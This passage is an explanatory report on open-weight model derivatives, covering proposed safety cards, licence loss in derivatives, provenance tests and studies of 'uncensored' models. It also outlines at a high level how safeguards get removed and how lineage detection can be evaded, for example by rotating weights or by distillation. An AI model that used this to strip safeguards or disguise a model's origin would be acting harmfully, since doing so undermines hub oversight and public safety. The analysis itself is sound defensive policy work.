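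When information is missing, consumers search GitHub and research papers, ask other users, run small tests or switch to another model. These tests could reveal weakened refusals, but only if consumers think to check for them.

The sample was small, and only 5% to 7% of the people invited took part. People who answer a survey about documentation may care about it more than most, in which case the true rate of complete documentation would be below 22%. The survey covered ordinary publishing, so its findings may not apply to people who deliberately remove safeguards. These people may leave out details for other reasons, or describe the removal openly because it attracts users.

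### A safety card for Larkfield-8B-Tutor

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card to fill these gaps, with priority given to three kinds of information. Heritage covers the base model and any other models that influenced the new one, for example by writing its training data. Alignment provenance describes how developers trained the model to behave safely and whether the feedback came from people or other AI systems. Operational safety tests show how the model responds to realistic attempts at misuse.

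The table fills in part of the proposed card for Tutor. The fields are real, but the entries are invented and assume that the teacher has now tested both models on the same 200 harmful requests.

| Part of the card | Field | The teacher's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage | Base model | Larkfield-8B |
| Heritage | Model merging | No |
| Heritage | Other models that influenced this one | A commercial chatbot wrote half of the exercises |
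| Heritage | Remaining uncertainty | Tutor may have picked up the chatbot's style of refusing |
| Alignment provenance | Fine-tuning on examples | Yes, written partly by people and partly by the chatbot |
| Alignment provenance | Safety-specific tuning | None after Larkfield's own |
| Operational safety | Direct harmful requests | Answered 22 of 200 (Larkfield-8B answered 6) |
| Operational safety | The same requests as role-play | Answered 58 of 200 (Larkfield-8B answered 16) |
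| Operational safety | Pressure over several messages | Not tested |
| Known gaps | Insufficiently tested areas | All languages except English |

In this example, the homework exercises raised the compliance rate for direct requests from 3% to 11%, and the role-play test revealed a larger weakness. Neither change would appear on Tutor's current card or on Larkfield's. With 200 test requests, the margin of error around 11% runs from about 7% to 16%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20, the teacher might have seen two harmful answers from Tutor and one from Larkfield, which would have been very weak evidence of an increase.

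Under the proposed rules, a safety card applies only to the release it describes, and anyone who modifies the model should update the heritage section and test again. Uploaders may refer to the base model's safety card but may not copy it word for word. The hobbyist who merged Tutor with a story-writing model would therefore have to name both parent models and run new tests.

Completing the card would clearly take a lot of work. Eight of its nine parts are "strongly recommended" for every open-weight model, and only the part on numerical benchmarks is optional. Individuals made about 88% of the models in Chakraborti and colleagues' study, and the producers in the survey already lacked time for ordinary cards. Redistributors would have even more work, because the template also calls for new evaluations of redistributed models, and some accounts publish thousands of such models.

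Chae and colleagues consider the objection that mandatory disclosure costs a lot and often fails to inform people. They reply that such failures mostly involve notices for ordinary consumers, whereas people who build on models have technical skills. They also suggest requiring more detail for riskier models. These replies address the concern about informing readers better than the concern about the burden on uploaders. Testing only direct requests and role-play, as the teacher did, would take uploaders much less work than completing the whole form.

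Some of the fields could also do harm. One covers the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards, and another covers the effort required. This information would help a cautious developer, but publishing it would also help people who want to remove the safeguards.

### False and copied cards

Uploaders fill in the form themselves, so it is only as reliable as they are. They could invent test results, leave out a parent model or paste in the base model's card despite the rule against copying. A company might also disclose a lot of information that looks reassuring but has little to do with actual safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

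Chae and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to present their models favourably, a problem they say affects every system based on disclosure. Their main reply is that selective disclosure becomes harder when the model card, acceptable use policy and licence must all agree. They also recommend outside audits, checks by hubs and independent tests by users.

Agreement between documents is weak protection against a false model card. The hobbyist's safety card, policy and licence could all describe a harmless homework helper and leave out the story-writing model. A dishonest uploader could make the documents agree in this way on purpose.

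Copied cards are easier to catch than invented compliance rates, because a hub can easily compare a derivative's card with its parent's, while checking a compliance rate requires running the model. The outside audits and independent tests would therefore be the main way to detect false cards, and they would be useful even for models with no safety card. A safety card could still make testing less work by giving the auditor a specific claim to check.

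## What do licences still restrict after a model is modified?

A developer who wants to forbid certain uses of an open-weight model needs a licence or usage policy, because a model card can only inform people. The developer also needs everyone who modifies and re-uploads the model to keep those terms attached.

### Four kinds of terms

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use, change and share a model for any purpose. Anyone who redistributes it must include the full licence text, a copyright notice and the credits to earlier authors, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). None of these conditions concerns safety, so someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result with the right notices has complied with the licence. Chae and colleagues trace this to the wording of Apache 2.0. Section 2 grants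 broad, unconditional rights and section 4 lists every condition on redistribution, which leaves no room for a limit on use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, also rules out any licence that restricts use in a particular field of activity.

Meta's Llama licence restricts use through an acceptable use policy, and Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), such as the one for the language model BLOOM, contain their own use restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as machine-learning licences, which prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed licences of this type by hand and found that they commonly require applications to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence.

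A ban on surveillance restricts how people use a model. Weakening the model's refusals isn't surveillance, so it breaches the licence only if another clause covers it. Prohibitions differ substantially between developers, according to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which Chae and colleagues cite, so the same modification can breach one licence but not another.

A licence clause that banned all removal of safeguards would also affect legitimate work. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss public institutions, removed the refusals from their own release candidates and gave outside evaluators access to the results. An independent researcher would need the developer's permission to run the same tests on a model whose licence had such a clause.

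Some developers combine a permissive licence with a separate usage policy, as Alibaba does for Qwen and the Apertus team does for Apertus. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides the policy, because the developer has already granted everyone the right to use the model without limits.

| Terms | Example | What a modifier must pass on | Does removing safeguards breach the terms? |
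|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Apache 2.0, MIT | Licence text, copyright notice, credits | No |
| Llama licence | Meta's Llama models | Commonly the original terms, which include the use policy | Only if a clause covers removal, since a list of forbidden uses doesn't |
| Responsible AI Licence | BLOOM | Commonly the original terms, with their use restrictions | The same |
| Permissive licence and separate policy | Qwen, Apertus | Licence text, copyright notice, credits | Not the licence; the policy only if it covers removal and binds the modifier |

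One model can also have two sets of terms. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other developers' base models on the outputs of its own large model. These smaller models have an MIT licence, but the base models' terms also apply, so a downloader who reads only the MIT label will miss those terms.

### Which terms are most common?

Of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, 61.4% had a permissive licence, according to Chae and colleagues. Apache 2.0 covered 223 models and MIT another 63. Customised licences with use policies covered 17.8%, and Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy, made up 3.4%. Most of the rest had no explicit licence. Almost a third of the permissive group are Qwen models, which Alibaba's separate usage policy also covers.

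Permissive licences are about as common across Hugging Face as a whole. In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues categorised licence entries for 605,367 models and found that 19.0% were machine-learning licences. Most models on the site (65%, according to Stalnaker's data) have no recognisable licence tag. This doesn't make them free to use, because the owner of a work without a licence keeps all rights to it by default.

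To measure how licences have changed over time, Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to examine 2,875 of the most-downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models with no documented licence received 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. The share for models whose licences require attribution rose from 0.2% to 3.0%.

Models whose terms forbid particular uses seem to be losing share. In Longpre and colleagues' annual figures, licences with acceptable use policies fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025, while open-use licences rose from 54.1% to 55.1%. Longpre and colleagues describe open-use licences as declining steeply, and one of their chart captions suggests that licences with acceptable use policies are replacing them, but their figures for recent years don't show either trend.

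### Could a developer enforce its restrictions?

Open-source licences rest on copyright. They permit uses that copyright law would otherwise reserve for the owner, so they have little force if nobody owns a copyright. Courts accept that source code can be copyrighted, but it is less certain that weights can be, because copyright requires a human author and a training process computes the weights. No court has settled the question. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than code to qualify, citing Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). If weights don't qualify, a developer can't use copyright law against someone who ignores the licence. The notice conditions in Apache 2.0 would then be as hard to enforce as the use restrictions in the Llama licence.

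The developer could rely on contract law instead, but a contract requires agreement. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making users accept them or clearly drawing attention to them. Chae and colleagues cite a 2014 case against the bookseller Barnes & Noble as an example. A usage policy is even harder to enforce if the model's page doesn't link to it.

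In general, only the copyright owner or a party to the contract can enforce a licence. If a scammer used a modified Llama model to cheat a pensioner, the pensioner could not normally sue for breach of Meta's licence. Meta could, but it would first have to learn about the misuse and identify the scammer, who might live in another country.

Licences can still matter in court despite these doubts. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues mention a Milan court that treated a company's distribution of software as infringement because the company had not met the conditions of a permissive licence. However, that case involved ordinary software, for which copyright is much clearer than it is for models.

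### How Apertus records agreement

The developers of Apertus 1.5 record users' agreement to their terms. The weights have an Apache 2.0 licence and a separate acceptable use policy. People download the models from Hugging Face through a gate that records their acceptance of the policy, so they can't easily claim that they never saw the terms. The gate also gives the developers a way to send updates to people who deploy the model.

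The same licence and gate cover the intermediate versions that the team saved during training, which are less cautious than the finished model. On a test of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% after its first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% after its final alignment training. If the team had gated only the finished model, anyone could have downloaded a less cautious version without having to modify the model or accept the policy.

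The policy accepted at the gate can't bind people who get the model elsewhere without accepting it. Apache 2.0 lets a downloader repost the model on an open page, where the next user may see only the Apache licence. It is also unclear whether the policy binds those who accepted it, given the argument that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for use limits. One could reply that the policy is a separate promise, which a person can make even if the licence doesn't require it. Xu and colleagues don't claim that their arrangement is legally sufficient.

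Few downloads involve any recorded agreement. In Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, gated models received about 3.6% of downloads, while models with an acceptable use policy in their licence received 9.7%. Even if every gated model had such a licence, more than 60% of downloads under these licences would still have been ungated.

### Reasons to restrict uses anyway

Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement in court is difficult, but argue that restrictions can work in other ways. A use policy sets out what the developer considers unacceptable, and a community can adopt those expectations even if nobody sues. Requiring users to acknowledge the policy before they download the model adds a small obstacle to misuse. Members of a hub can also report obvious violations.

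The most practical benefit of a licence restriction may be that it gives a hub a reason to act. Hubs set their own hosting rules, so they don't have to wait for a court to decide whether weights are copyrightable. A moderator who finds a Llama derivative without the Llama terms can cite that omission without running the model. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs remove, delist or restrict models that are repeatedly associated with documented misuse. Licence terms give a hub little basis for acting when the base model has a permissive licence, as most popular models do, because the maker of a safety-removed version may have followed every condition.

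There is no good evidence yet on how much misuse these measures prevent. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and expect cause and effect to be hard to establish. Llama's use policy hasn't stopped people from removing its safeguards, since Llama was one of the main sources of models with their safeguards removed in the 10a Labs survey. But Llama is also one of the most popular model families, and nobody knows how many more people would have removed its safeguards without the policy.

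Another objection is that private companies write these rules on their own. Chae and colleagues summarise Klyman as arguing that restrictions on conduct are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on writing malware for criminals would probably pass this test, but a ban on legal role-play between adults is much harder to defend.

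Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 adapted to AI models. It would cover rights other than copyright, attach an acceptable use policy to the licence, and replace the copyright notice with a model card. It would also state what people may do with a model's outputs, including whether they may train other models on them. This would remove the conflict between licence and policy, but it would not by itself prove that a person who downloaded a copy from someone else had agreed to the terms.

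### When a derivative gets a looser licence than its parent

Suppose Larkfield's licence forbids fraud and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the original terms. The schoolteacher accepts these terms on Larkfield's gated page, trains Tutor, and selects Apache 2.0 from the drop-down list without attaching Larkfield's licence. The hobbyist finds Tutor on its ungated page and sees only the Apache label. After the merge, the redistributor copies that label to the compressed version, and a stranger uses it to write scam messages.

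The teacher can't grant rights that Larkfield never gave away. At most, the Apache licence covers what the teacher added to the model. What this means for each person depends largely on whether copyright protects weights:

| Person | Terms they saw | If copyright protects weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Larkfield's, which they accepted | Broke the licence by leaving out its terms | Probably broke a contract with Larkfield |
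| Hobbyist and redistributor | Apache 2.0 | Shared Larkfield's work without permission, though in good faith | Probably broke no agreement |
| Scammer | Apache 2.0 | Committed fraud and probably infringed Larkfield's copyright | Committed fraud, but probably broke no agreement with Larkfield |

If weights have no copyright protection, the teacher's choice of label in effect frees everyone further down the chain from Larkfield's restriction. Larkfield could sue the teacher, who has done little harm, but probably not the scammer. Its best option would be to ask the hub to correct the licence on Tutor's page. The merge and the compressed copy would still have the wrong label until someone corrected their pages too.

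Laufer and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their parents and found that licences tend to shift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. (Copyleft licences allow modification but require derivatives to keep the same terms.) Changes between any two licences overwhelmingly ran in one direction. For example, when a Llama 3 licence and Apache 2.0 appeared in the same pair, the parent typically had the Llama 3 licence. They also note that the new licence sometimes departs from the parent's terms.

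They suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences. Some uploaders may instead be choosing a familiar option without checking the parent's terms, as the teacher did. The direction of the drift doesn't show whether uploaders relicensed deliberately or carelessly, or how many derivatives break their parents' terms. Counting those derivatives would require comparing each one's full documentation with its parent's licence, because a page labelled "Apache 2.0" may still include the original terms in a separate file.

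### Licence changes in applications

Most of the detailed evidence on lost licence terms concerns applications that use a model, rather than derivatives of it. This matters because a derivative is usually a modified copy of the parent's weights, while an application may contain only a line of code that loads a model from elsewhere.

Jewitt and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that ran them, excluding programs that only mentioned them. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictive clauses. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to applications with a licence of the same type. The researchers' software could recommend a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most conflicts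 came from a poor choice of licence rather than from irreconcilable terms.

These figures probably overstate how often developers breach model licences. The licence on a GitHub repository normally covers the application's own code. If the application fetches the model from its original page, the developer may not have redistributed the weights, and a user can still find the model's licence on that page. But someone who installs the application may never visit the page, so they can miss the restriction even if nobody has breached it.

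*Don't Trust the Label* traces licences from training datasets through models to applications. In its sample, machine-learning licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive licence. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, and had a known licence, 314 dropped the model's machine-learning licence. The increase from the earlier study's 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that compliance improved, because the two studies used different samples and methods. The later study included only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

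Jewitt and colleagues call the loss or replacement of these obligations "licence laundering". They found that 62.3% of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application included at least one item with no declared licence. Every combination of dataset, model and application counts as a separate chain, so this percentage depends heavily on a few popular items. One widely used model for comparing sentences has 21 declared training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The figure also mainly concerns rights to training data, which have little to do with whether a model refuses harmful requests.

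Even models labelled with permissive licences often lack the documents those licences require. In an audit of "permissive-washing", Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. When models did have the required notices, only 5.75% of the applications that used them preserved the notices.

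The audit didn't measure whether derivatives keep these notices. A careful modifier can find the text of Apache 2.0 online and add it, but can't preserve a copyright notice that the parent model never had. If modifiers often fail to pass on a standard licence text, a hub can't expect them to pass on a long list of forbidden uses without help.

### Does a licence label indicate how a model behaves?

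Changing a model's licence label or adding a tag does not change its weights, so Tutor would answer the same harmful requests under Apache 2.0, MIT or Larkfield's own licence.

The little evidence available here points against treating a restrictive licence as a sign that a cautious developer trained a safer model. Xu and colleagues compared several models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they combined with attempts to trick the model into answering. These attempts succeeded 39.2% of the time on Llama 3.3, which has a use-restricted licence, but only 1.6% of the time on Qwen3.5, from a family that Alibaba releases mostly under Apache 2.0. The rates for the two Apertus 1.5 models were 26.5% and 29.1%. These models are too few, and differ too much in size, to establish a general pattern.

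A mismatch between a derivative's licence and its parent's is slightly more informative, because it may show that the uploader ignored the parent's terms. But licences often loosen when people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, so a hub that treated every mismatch as a warning would flag harmless models such as the teacher's homework helper. It would also miss any model with its safeguards removed whose maker had copied the parent's licence.

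## Can a derivative be traced to its base model?

A hub can compare a derivative's licence or safety tests with its parent's only if it knows which model the parent is. The uploader usually provides this information. Researchers have developed methods that infer a model's parent from its answers or weights, which could help when the uploader doesn't name the parent or names the wrong one.

### Family trees from declared parents

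When an uploader names a base model, Hugging Face adds a tag with the base model's identifier and the kind of derivative. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags by drawing an arrow from each base model to every model tagged as its derivative. A model without such a tag sits at the top of its own tree.

This method reproduces every mistake in the tags. If the schoolteacher had left the field empty, Tutor would look like an original model, and its descendants would lose their link to Larkfield-8B. If the schoolteacher had named the wrong model, Tutor and its descendants would appear in the wrong family tree. Partial declarations, like the hobbyist's, are harder to notice because the resulting tree looks complete.

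Filling in missing parent models takes a lot of work. *modelDNA* reports that Horwitz and colleagues, who built a map of Hugging Face called the Model Atlas, had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand, and that Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose corrections.

The rest of a model's documentation sometimes names the parent. Longpre and colleagues told their annotators to check the model card, the repository and any research paper. They counted a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights, so copying an architecture or code was not enough. Guessing the parent from similar metadata is less reliable, because Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent have more similar metadata, on average, than a fine-tune and its parent.

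Some disputes concern developers who say they trained a model from scratch. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The group's analysis went offline, and according to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

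### How far do people trace a model's lineage?

In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers traced lineage beyond the immediate parent. The sample was too small for the difference between the groups to mean much. Respondents could select several obstacles:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information is scattered across hubs, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
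| The creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derivatives have no clear link to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| Lineage information has no standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent names make lineage hard to follow | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Ajibode and colleagues conclude that few people trace lineage because documentation is poor, not because they lack interest. But interest also seems limited in their own data. When asked for their three main concerns about reusing models, only 16.0% of producers and 6.3% of consumers chose hidden or undocumented dependencies on other models.

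People who check a base model mostly trust the information on its page. About 60% of producers and 40% of consumers used the hub's tags and model cards, while 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. A false declaration on the page would therefore mislead most of the people who check.

### A test that compares answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only a model's answers, so it also works on models that a company offers online without releasing the weights. It works because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a hub wants to know whether Tutor descends from Larkfield-8B. The example below uses invented numbers but follows the real test's steps.

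1. The tester draws 1,000 short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Each model gives its most likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. Tutor and Larkfield-8B give the same token on 520 prompts, so their similarity, $\mu$, is 0.52.
3. The tester repeats this with ten control models, which have similar abilities but can't be Tutor's ancestors. The closest control agrees with Tutor on 450 prompts, a similarity of 0.45.
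4. A z-test checks whether chance could explain the gap between Larkfield-8B and each control. For $T$ prompts, a control with similarity $\mu_i$, and $\bar{\mu}$ as the average of $\mu$ and $\mu_i$, the standard formula is

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}$$

For the closest control, $z$ is about 3.1. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.09% of the time (p = 0.0009). Because each of the ten comparisons could produce a false alarm, the tester applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control has the largest p-value, and it is below even the strictest limit of 0.005, so all ten comparisons pass. The tester concludes that Tutor is a derivative of Larkfield-8B.

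With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, $z$ would be about 1 and the test would find no relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of Hugging Face models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (its recall). More prompts raise recall but lower precision, because the test starts to detect slight resemblances between unrelated models. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

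The choice of controls matters even more. With four random controls, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. Two medical models can agree often because they cover the same subject, and using general chatbots as controls would make that agreement look like evidence of ancestry.

The test usually still works after ordinary fine-tuning. The true parent was the closest match for 93% of derivatives in one collection and 89% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy training on large, varied datasets can remove the resemblance, and they did not study deliberate attempts to disguise a model.

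Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, reran the test on 160 real parent-child pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs. They report a recall of 91.25% and a precision of 99.32%, which works out to 146 relationships found and one false match. At one error per 2,400 comparisons, a hub that compared 4,500 uploads a day with ten base models would still get about 19 false matches a day. The real rate could be much higher or lower, since one error is too few for a reliable estimate.

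### Tests that compare weights

A hub stores the files, so it can also compare weights without running the models. One common measure, cosine similarity, treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and gives 1 if the lists are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning changes most weights so little that a derivative usually scores close to 1 against its parent.

*modelDNA* describes a tool that estimates the probability that one model descends from another. The tool takes about two minutes per model and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take 15 gigabytes to download. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the weights can be compared directly. It combines cosine similarity with three other statistics, such as how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, and reports a parent only if the probability is at least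 0.90.

| What happened to the model | What the tool found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Probability of at least 0.998 for the true parent |
| Continued training on a large new dataset | At least 0.980 |
| The developer's own training to follow instructions | At least 0.943 |
| Compression to 4 bits in the GGUF format | Cosine similarity of 0.998 with the parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model |
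| Compression to 4 bits in another format, GPTQ | No verdict, though the true parent ranked first |
| Extra layers, from 32 to 48 | No match |

The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main benchmark and named no wrong parent in 107 comparisons. The highest probability it gave a wrong parent was 0.66, which is in the range where it gives no firm answer. These results are good, but the benchmark is small and the tool's two developers built it themselves. With only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%.

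A determined uploader could still evade the tool. Reordering or rotating the weights without changing the model's behaviour defeats three of the tool's four statistics. The tool also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs, because the new model inherits no weights.

### Which model came first?

The similarity between Tutor and Larkfield-8B can't show which is the parent, because similarity is the same in both directions. Li and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

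Suppose the witness is a legal assistant that someone else fine-tuned from Larkfield-8B. With each model represented as a point in space, training on homework exercises moved Tutor in one direction from Larkfield-8B, and training on legal documents moved the assistant in another. Separate training runs usually produce nearly perpendicular changes. If the changes are also the same size, the three models form a triangle with an angle of 90° at Larkfield-8B and 45° at each derivative. The cosine of the angle is 0 at the parent and about 0.71 at each derivative, so the model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

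In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, this method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's metadata and descriptions, so that figure depends on declared parentage. The test also assumed that each pair was a parent and child. Distinguishing such pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

The method can fail when a derivative has changed very little. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two derivatives' changes, and $\lambda$ the size of the suspected child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The child has the higher cosine only if $\rho < \lambda/2$. If an edit to a few weights produces a total change one tenth the size of the witness's, $\rho$ must be below 0.05. The method could therefore fail on models whose safeguards were removed by small direct edits.

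### Why merges are harder

A merge has several parents, so the family tree becomes a network. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of part of their analysis for this reason. Merges are also a problem for tests that look for one best match. One version of Nikolić and colleagues' test searches among several candidates and requires the closest to match better than all the others. If a merge agrees almost equally often with both parents, the test may report no parent.

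Comparing weights can get around this, because most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Suppose the story-writing model also descends from Larkfield-8B, and the hobbyist's merge is 60% Tutor and 40% story-writing model. If a weight is 1.02 in Tutor and 0.95 in the story-writing model, it is 0.6 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.992 in the merge. The method in *modelDNA* finds the percentages that best fit about half a million weights. It first subtracts the shared base model's weights, because the parents are otherwise too similar to tell apart.

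For one real merge of three models, the published proportions were 36%, 34% and 30%, and the method estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, the tool did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

The method also needs a list of candidate parents. When the developers left one model's true parent off the list, the calculation assigned 44% to a grandparent. The hub would have the same problem with the hobbyist's merge if it did not already suspect that the story-writing model was a parent.

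### Mapping a whole hub

Horwitz and colleagues' Model Atlas comes with a dataset of 1.1 million models. *modelDNA* infers relationships between models from their weights, and its public map covers only 55 models and 116 links.

Casper and colleagues argue that current methods can't infer parentage across a whole hub, because this would take millions of comparisons between models and thousands of new models may arrive every day. That is true of a complete family tree, but a hub could instead compare each upload with only the tool's 37 reference models. At two minutes per upload, checking 4,500 uploads a day would take 150 hours of processing, or about seven machines running continuously. The hub would learn that the hobbyist's compressed merge came from Larkfield-8B, but not that Tutor was one of the models in between. It would also miss models in unsupported formats and models whose base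 isn't on the list.

### Watermarks in weights

A developer could make tracing easier by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Some watermarks change how software picks the model's words, but users can switch that software off. Others are part of the weights and may consist of faint numerical noise or an unusual response that the developer can check for.

Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for identifying AI-generated content can become undetectable after a model is compressed, fine-tuned, merged or pruned (has its less important weights deleted). They give no detection rates and note that researchers have no standard benchmark for realistic combinations of these changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. Most derivatives on a hub come from changes like these, so a watermark they make undetectable would be of little use for tracing a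 derivative to its base model.

Developers don't seem to rely on watermarks either. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 well-known model families and found no mention of any method for tracing provenance, though some developers may use watermarks without saying so.

### AI bills of materials

Software companies often keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials can list a model's parent models, training data, licence and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX are two standard formats. If every model had a complete bill of materials, a hub could trace each model's lineage automatically.

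Software can generate these bills of materials from a model's page, but it can only copy what the uploader wrote. Erfan and colleagues generated bills this way for their study and found few entries on safety risks. The bills were all valid and had the fields CycloneDX requires, so a bill can pass a format check and still contain almost no information about safety.

Bills of materials are easier to produce for ordinary software than for models because programs list the packages they need in files that installation tools read. Jewitt and colleagues point out that models have no equivalent, and that existing audit tools can't follow a chain from a dataset through a model to an application. A fine-tuned model with a full set of weights runs even if its maker never names its base model. Adapters are an exception, since nobody can use one without knowing which base model it needs.

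In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 60% of producers and 34.7% of consumers said mandatory use of SPDX 3.0's AI profile would likely meet resistance. One producer said that tracking every data source was "like trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". Respondents were more positive about other ways to show lineage. A visual lineage graph was among producers' three favourite measures, and consumers' top three included a requirement to disclose parent models and other dependencies.

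### What does lineage reveal about safety?

A moderator who knows that Tutor descends from Larkfield-8B can look up Larkfield's safety tests and known flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that biases and security weaknesses in a popular base model can spread to many derivatives, and that a fix helps only if the derivatives' maintainers adopt it. With a reliable record of each model's base, a hub could tell those maintainers which models to retest.

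Knowing a derivative's parent doesn't show whether it kept the parent's safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them (see the next section). Provenance tests can't detect this reliably because they measure a model's overall similarity to its parent. In the *modelDNA* benchmark, one ordinary fine-tune had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool classified it as a compressed copy. A small edit that removed a model's refusals could produce the same result, so a hub would have to test how the model answers harmful requests to learn whether its safeguards remain.

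## Do release details show which derivatives are unsafe?

A hub has too many derivatives to test how each one answers harmful requests. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one language model takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, installing the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 would have taken one machine about 13 years. The best evidence that release details could replace some of this testing concerns labels such as "uncensored".

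### Derivatives labelled "uncensored"

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "role-play" and found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models. A script then picked 20 for testing. It kept models that seemed to have weakened safeguards and could run on local hardware, and favoured the largest and newest in each base family. Five unmodified models served as controls.

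Each model received 50 requests on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. The language model DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The study avoided published test sets because people who remove safeguards may have trained their models on them. All but three of the requests were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. Partial and full answers counted as compliance, while refusals, errors and nonsense did not.

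| Group | Models | Average compliance rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 20 | 80.0% | 11.4 points |
| Unmodified | 5 | 19.2% | 12.0 points |

The gap is far too large for the choice of requests to explain, though some details are less certain. GPT-5 classified the answers, and in a check of 300 of them, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. Those of Llama 3.3 70B, another candidate judge, matched only 68.3% of the time. Sokhansanj alone edited the requests and classified the answers in this check, so the high agreement shows that GPT-5 applied Sokhansanj's definitions consistently, but other people might classify the answers differently. Some of the requests tested Chinese rules on deepfakes and social stability, and unmodified models often answered these, so the 19.2% probably includes answers that many readers would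 consider harmless.

The controls also differed a lot. An official DeepSeek model complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. A hub that labeled every model with over 30% compliance unsafe would flag a developer's own release. Among the modified models, neither size nor compression had a consistent effect on compliance. The most compliant was a merge, which refused less often than one of the models that went into it, and the second most compliant was a compressed copy.

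These results show that a model whose page has the label is likely to answer harmful requests readily. They don't show how many unlabelled derivatives would do the same, because the study compared labelled derivatives with unmodified models.

### Safeguards lost by accident

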